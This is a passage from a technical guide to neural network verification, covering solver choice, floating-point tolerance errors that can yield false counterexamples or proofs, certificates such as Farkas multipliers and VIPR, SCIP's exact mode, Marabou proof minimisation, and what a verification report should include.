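It makes sense to first try the low-compute methods from the previous section. SuperSimple, which uses only these methods, settled 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in 2026, but the organisers marked 14 of its answers on the 3-SAT benchmark as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. The table gives a rough guide for the remaining problems.

| Consideration | Favours a MILP solver | Favours a specialised verifier |
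|---|---|---|
| Network size | Up to a few hundred unstable neurons | Thousands of unstable neurons |
| Type of model | Small ReLU or binarized networks, tree ensembles | Large ReLU networks, sigmoid, GELU, attention |
| Number of inputs | Many inputs, if few neurons are unstable | Up to about ten inputs, by splitting the region |
| Kind of property | Unusual distances, extra constraints on the inputs, an objective to optimise | Robustness at a fixed radius, other properties in VNN-LIB |
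| Hardware | Ordinary processor cores | A graphics processor |
| Answer needed | Exact minimum margin or distortion | Yes or no |

The limit of a few hundred unstable neurons is approximate, as the solving times in the previous section showed. For a network near this limit, a short run of both a MILP solver and a specialised verifier on the same ten or twenty inputs is more informative than any rule.

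Tree ensembles are an exception to the usual division because they have specialised verifiers, such as Veritas. A MILP is still useful for them when the goal is to find the misclassified input nearest to a given one. Specialised tools have had mixed results on binarized networks. On the 2026 benchmark of binarized traffic-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of 45 problems, but no tool proved any property. Those networks have about a million parameters or more and are far larger than any that Kim and Luedtke tested with integer programming.

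A MILP solver used to be the better choice for properties that compare two networks, because the user can write any linear constraint between the two networks' variables. VNN-LIB 2.0 has narrowed this advantage. In 2026, the specialised verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 50 problems that compared collision-avoidance networks of the same structure, and another specialised verifier, PyRAT, settled 40.

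Licensing can also determine the choice. Gurobi is commercial software, and some specialised verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, also use it. The 2026 entrant n2v is fully open source and uses the free LP solver HiGHS, but it solved only about half as many problems as α,β-CROWN.

If the network is too large for a MILP solver but the user needs a numerical answer, a specialised verifier can narrow down the minimum distortion by binary search, as described earlier. Ten tests reduce the initial interval to about a thousandth of its width if none of them times out. The same procedure works for the minimum margin, with each test checking whether the margin always stays above a given value.

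## Checking that the solver's answer is correct

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. The answer "no counterexample exists" depends on the whole search, because any part the solver wrongly discarded could contain one. The search tree for the two-neuron network has only five nodes, but in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) report proofs averaging about 300,000 steps for a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

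Some researchers consider it generally infeasible to prove that a verifier's code is correct, because the code is too complex. A verifier can instead write out its proof for a much smaller program to check.

### How tolerances let a neuron slip

MILP solvers normally compute in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result to a fixed number of digits, so they accept small errors. The integrality tolerance is how far a binary variable may be from 0 or 1, and the feasibility tolerance is how far a solution may violate a constraint.

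Suppose the integrality tolerance is 0.00001 and someone has encoded the two-neuron network with M = 100,000. At the corner (1, −1), the first neuron receives 0 and should output 0. If the solver sets d1 to 0.00001, the constraint a1 ≤ M·d1 allows an output of 1:

| | True network | Solver, M = 100,000 | Solver, M = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| a1 | 0 | 1 | 0.00002 |
| a2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
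| Margin | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.49998 |

The solver treats neuron 1 as off and reports a counterexample that does not exist. With tight constants, the same slip is harmless.

Violated constraints can also have large effects in a deep network. If a neuron's output is wrong by 0.000001 and each of the next three layers multiplies the error by 50, the score is wrong by 0.125.

Both tolerances admit points that the real network cannot produce, so on their own they lead to false counterexamples. Running the network on the solver's counterexample exposes a false one, but rejecting it does not prove the property. If the solver reports a false margin of −0.5, it has discarded every part of the search space whose lower bound is above −0.5, and one of those parts may contain a real counterexample with a margin of −0.2.

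Rounding inside the solver is more dangerous, because it can also produce false proofs. *A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming* (2021) warns that small rounding errors can accumulate until a solver wrongly declares a problem infeasible. If misclassification is one of the constraints, an "infeasible" result is taken as proof that the property holds.

The danger is greatest when the minimum margin is close to zero. If the computed bound is wrong by at most 0.000001, a bound of 0.5 is safe, but with a bound of 0.0000004 the true minimum could be negative. Solvers also stop once the best solution and the proved bound are close enough, and only the bound can prove robustness. With a permitted gap of 0.001, a solver could report an optimal margin of 0.0004 when its proved bound is −0.0003.

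### Three versions of the same network

A verification result involves three versions of the network, and they can disagree:

| Version | Arithmetic | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| The mathematical network | Exact real numbers | None from rounding |
| The solver's model | Floating point with tolerances | A wrong bound or a wrongly discarded part |
| The deployed program | Floating point, often with 32 bits or fewer | Scores that differ from the mathematical ones |

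Suppose the correct class of the two-neuron network scores 2.00000001 instead of 2.5. The minimum margin is then 0.00000001, and the mathematical network has the property. A program that uses 32-bit numbers stores the score of 2.00000001 as 2, because the next number it can represent is about 2.00000024. The two scores then tie at (1, 0), so the deployed program fails.

Rounding can also make a function decrease where the exact function does not. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives the example of softsign, an activation function that divides x by |x| + 1. Softsign never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 for an input of 15 and about 0.93749994 for a slightly larger input.

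The order of operations also affects the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ slightly, so the same network can produce different scores on hardware that adds numbers in a different order. The ONNX file that a verifier reads does not specify this order.

Most verifiers ignore the difference between exact and floating-point arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. Published work has shown that verifiers using floating-point arithmetic can certify networks that are unsafe as deployed.

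For ordinary networks with comfortable margins, the practical effect seems to be small. Murray tested a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic in the network on three normally trained image classifiers. For certified test images at the usual radius, a search found no counterexamples that were ordinary 8-bit images. It did find counterexamples for other inputs very close to a decision boundary, at radii of about 0.000002 or less. The search was incomplete, so the first result is encouraging but not a guarantee.

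### Safety margins and outward rounding

The simplest precaution is to require the proved lower bound on the margin to be well above zero. If every score the deployed program computes is within 0.01 of its exact value throughout the region, the margin between two scores can be wrong by at most 0.02. The program's margin is therefore positive throughout the region if the proved minimum exceeds 0.02 plus an allowance for the solver's error. Without a proved limit on these errors, requiring a higher bound makes a false proof less likely but does not rule it out.

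Outward rounding provides such a limit for the verifier's own calculations. The program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the computed range always contains the true one. To three decimal places, for example, one third becomes the range from 0.333 to 0.334. This matters for the neuron bounds in the MILP, because if ordinary rounding turns a neuron's true upper bound of 0.0000004 into 0, the encoder treats the neuron as always off. According to Murray, PyRAT already uses outward rounding.

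Limiting the deployed program's error is harder, because the limit has to hold for every input in the region. Murray does this for a method that bounds how fast the margin can change as the input moves. The original input's margin must exceed the bound on this rate times the radius, plus a bound on the rounding error. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding the rounding term did not reduce certified accuracy on any of the models tested. In 32-bit arithmetic, it reduced certified accuracy from 95.40% to 95.31% on digits and from 35.95% to 27.52% on CIFAR-10. These figures depend on measurements that the developer makes in higher precision before deployment.

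Accounting for every operation separately can weaken results much more. GPUPoly, a bound propagation program, does this, and its result on the same CIFAR-10 network fell from 41.26% to 0.02% when its analysis ran in 32-bit arithmetic. FMIPVerify, a MILP-based verifier, allows for rounding in the network, but its published tests used images shrunk to 7×7 pixels.

A sound rounding analysis must also match the software in use. Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, replaces extremely small 32-bit and 64-bit results with zero and offers no supported way to turn this off. The standard model of floating-point error does not account for this, so the analysis needs slightly larger error terms.

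The most direct approach is to verify the program's source code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network C code for which the correct answers were known. On average, the verifiers gave correct answers for 11% of them and wrong answers for 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, so this approach is not yet a practical substitute for verifying the network's mathematical model.

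### A certificate for one closed branch

The solver's own errors are easier to eliminate, because each closed branch of a search tree can have a short proof. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some of them, multiplied by suitable positive numbers, add up to an impossible statement, such as 0 ≤ −0.5. These multipliers are called a Farkas certificate.

Take the two-neuron network with misclassification as a constraint, a1 + a2 ≥ 2.5. In node 5 of its search tree, both neurons are on, so d1 and d2 must be at least 1. The certificate uses six constraints, with all the variables moved to the left:

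| Constraint | Multiplier | After multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| a1 − x1 − x2 + 2·d1 ≤ 2 | 1 | a1 − x1 − x2 + 2·d1 ≤ 2 |
| a2 − x1 + x2 + 2·d2 ≤ 2 | 1 | a2 − x1 + x2 + 2·d2 ≤ 2 |
| −d1 ≤ −1 | 2 | −2·d1 ≤ −2 |
| −d2 ≤ −1 | 2 | −2·d2 ≤ −2 |
| x1 ≤ 1 | 2 | 2·x1 ≤ 2 |
| −a1 − a2 ≤ −2.5 | 1 | −a1 − a2 ≤ −2.5 |
| **Sum** | | **0 ≤ −0.5** |

The first two rows are big-M constraints, the next two record the branching decisions, and the last two are the edge of the square and the misclassification constraint. All the variables cancel out, so no input can satisfy all six.

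Nodes 2 and 4, which each have one neuron off, have similar certificates that also end in 0 ≤ −0.5. A checker then only has to confirm that the three closed nodes cover every case: neuron 1 off, neuron 1 on with neuron 2 off, and both on. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) formalises this last step, in which closing every part of a split closes the node above it.

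The same multipliers can prove a bound. Without the misclassification row, the other five rows add up to a1 + a2 ≤ 2, so the margin in node 5 is at least 0.5.

The certificate for a single node can always be fairly short. Gokavarapu's paper proving the big-M encoding exact also shows that when constraints on d variables contradict each other, at most d + 1 of those constraints are needed to prove it. The example has six variables, so seven constraints would always be enough. The full proof can still be very long because it needs a certificate for every closed node.

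The solver does not have to find the multipliers exactly. If it returns 1.99 instead of 2 for the constraint x1 ≤ 1, the sum becomes −0.01·x1 ≤ −0.51. This is still a contradiction, because x1 is at most 1 and so the left side is at least −0.01. A fast floating-point solver can therefore compute the multipliers, and a simple program can check them in exact arithmetic.

### Exact solving in SCIP 10

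*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes SCIP, an open-source MILP solver with an exact mode. In this mode, SCIP represents the problem's numbers as fractions and uses no tolerances, so a binary variable has to be exactly 0 or 1. The user turns the mode on with the parameter exact/enabled before loading the problem.

Doing every calculation with fractions would be very slow, so SCIP solves most LPs in floating point and then corrects their bounds to guarantee that they are valid, much as in the example with 1.99. It solves an LP exactly if this correction fails, and at selected points in the search, such as when every integer variable is fixed. When a heuristic finds an approximate solution, SCIP rounds and fixes the integer variables, then solves the remaining LP exactly.

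Every floating-point weight is a fraction, so SCIP can represent a trained network exactly, but the problem file must contain all the digits of each weight. For example, the 32-bit floating-point number closest to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015. If the file contains 0.1 instead, SCIP gives an exact answer for a slightly different network.

SCIP can also write a certificate in a format called VIPR, which *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) introduced. The file contains the problem, the best solution, the claimed bounds and a list of derived inequalities. Each derivation takes one of three forms:

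- adding up earlier inequalities with multipliers that are not negative
- rounding down the right side of a "≤" inequality if all its variables and coefficients are whole numbers
- making a temporary assumption, such as d1 = 0, and removing it once the other case leads to the same conclusion

These rules are simple enough for people without expertise in MILP solvers to write their own checkers. The format's developers provide one in C++, and a more rigorous one has formally verified code. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (Wood, Zhou and Wu, 2023) describes another, which turns the certificate into a logical formula for an SMT solver to check.

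### What the certificate leaves out

Before the search, a solver simplifies the problem in a step called presolve, for example by removing redundant constraints. VIPR cannot express this step, so the certificate covers only the simplified problem. SCIP also certifies that the final solution satisfies the original constraints. This helps when the solver finds a counterexample, but when it finds the classifier robust, there is no solution to check. If presolve wrongly removed the only counterexample, the certificate would still pass. Switching presolve off avoids this but may slow the search.

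*Certifying MIP-Based Presolve Reductions for 0–1 Integer Linear Programs* (Hoen, Oertel et al., 2024) shows how to produce proofs that certify presolve reductions when every variable is binary. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 9.0* (2024) reports tests in which writing these proofs made presolve 27% to 54% slower. The method could suit a binarized network with binary inputs, but not an ordinary ReLU network, whose encoding also has real-valued variables for the inputs and neuron outputs.

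The certificate is also useful only if it describes the problem the user intended. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) points out that an implementation error can put a different problem in the file. In neural network verification, the neuron bounds are a likely source of such errors. If a separate program computed an upper bound that is too low, the MILP leaves out real inputs, and the checker accepts a valid proof about the wrong problem. One remedy is to certify each neuron bound with its own multipliers. Another is to have a second, independently written program rebuild the constraints from the network file and compare them with those in the certificate.

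Exact solving also takes much longer. Hojny and colleagues compared the exact mode with ordinary SCIP on a standard collection of MILPs, using three random seeds per problem and a two-hour limit:

| Mode | Runs finished | Mean time on runs that all modes finished |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 161 | 798 s |
| Floating point, same features as exact | 235 | 223 s |
| Floating point, all features | 342 | 118 s |

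The exact mode was about seven times slower than ordinary SCIP on the runs that every mode finished, and about eleven times slower when the average included runs that only some modes finished. Roughly half of the slowdown occurs because the exact mode does not yet support some features. Writing and checking certificates takes extra time, but no more than solving the problem does. The tests used general optimisation problems, so the slowdown on neural networks may differ.

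An exact run therefore makes most sense for a few important properties on small networks, or for results with a proved margin close to zero. For a large test set, a floating-point run with a safety margin is more practical.

### Proofs from Marabou

Specialised verifiers can also produce evidence for their answers, in a form that depends on the method. Troxell and colleagues distinguish four kinds: multipliers for a relaxed problem, a division of the region with a bound for each piece, a refutation of every possible combination of neuron states, and a set that encloses all reachable outputs. A verifier may construct this evidence during its search without saving it in a form that another program can check.

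Marabou can save its proof as a search tree with a Farkas certificate for each closed branch. The proof also includes lemmas, which are tighter bounds that Marabou derived during the search. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. This conclusion depends on the shape of the ReLU, so a Farkas certificate alone cannot prove it, and the checker needs an extra rule.

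Marabou saves every lemma in case it is needed later, and most turn out to be unnecessary. Isac and colleagues remove these in two steps. First, they trace back from each closed branch to find the lemmas its certificate uses. Then they drop lemmas that are not needed for the contradiction. If a certificate ends in 0 ≤ −0.5 and a lemma contributed 0.3 of that difference, removing the lemma leaves 0 ≤ −0.2, which is still a contradiction.

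The table shows averages before and after both steps, over the queries that every version of the program solved. Each step is one certificate for a closed branch or a lemma.

| Networks | Proof steps | Checking time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66 → 7.8 s | 266 → 295 s |
| Control systems | 163,592 → 51,284 | 13.8 → 2.6 s | 87 → 93 s |
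| Digit classifier, 7 × 250 neurons | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 → 266 s | 1,278 → 1,583 s |
| Sentence classifiers | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 → 1.0 s | 14.7 → 14.9 s |
| Wine classifier | 55,343 → 34,853 | 2.7 → 1.9 s | 60.9 → 59.7 s |

On the digit classifier, checking a proof originally took longer than finding it. After minimisation, checking took about a sixth of the time, although the search became 24% slower.

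Smaller proofs also need less memory. On the collision-avoidance networks, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of 180 queries with a 16 GB limit. With the first step alone, no query ran out, and the number of proved properties rose from 82 to 107. Most of the other queries that had run out of memory reached the five-hour time limit instead.

These networks are small, and the test included every competition benchmark on which the proof-producing version of Marabou scales reasonably well. That version cannot yet produce proofs for bound propagation, which the fastest verifiers depend on. A separate checker, whose code is formally verified, does not yet support the lemmas. The proofs are about the mathematical network, so they do not cover rounding in the deployed program.

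### What to report with a result

A reader can judge a verification result only if the report gives enough detail to repeat or check it. It should include:

1. **The network and property files**, including the number format of the weights and the treatment of ties.
2. **The software and settings**, including the solver's version, tolerances, permitted gap, time limit and use of presolve.
3. **The source of the neuron bounds**, and whether the program rounded them outward.
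4. **The proved lower bound on the margin** if the solver minimised it, along with the safety margin that the user required. "Robust" alone hides how close the result was to zero.
5. **Every counterexample in full**, with the scores that the deployed program gives for it. If an apparent counterexample fails this check, the property is undecided unless a further run settles it.
6. **The number of undecided cases**, with timeouts and numerical failures listed separately.
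7. **The certificate and the checker**, if there are any, and the steps they leave out.
8. **The deployed program's number format, library and hardware**, with a bound on its rounding error. If no such bound exists, the report should state that the proof covers only the mathematical network.
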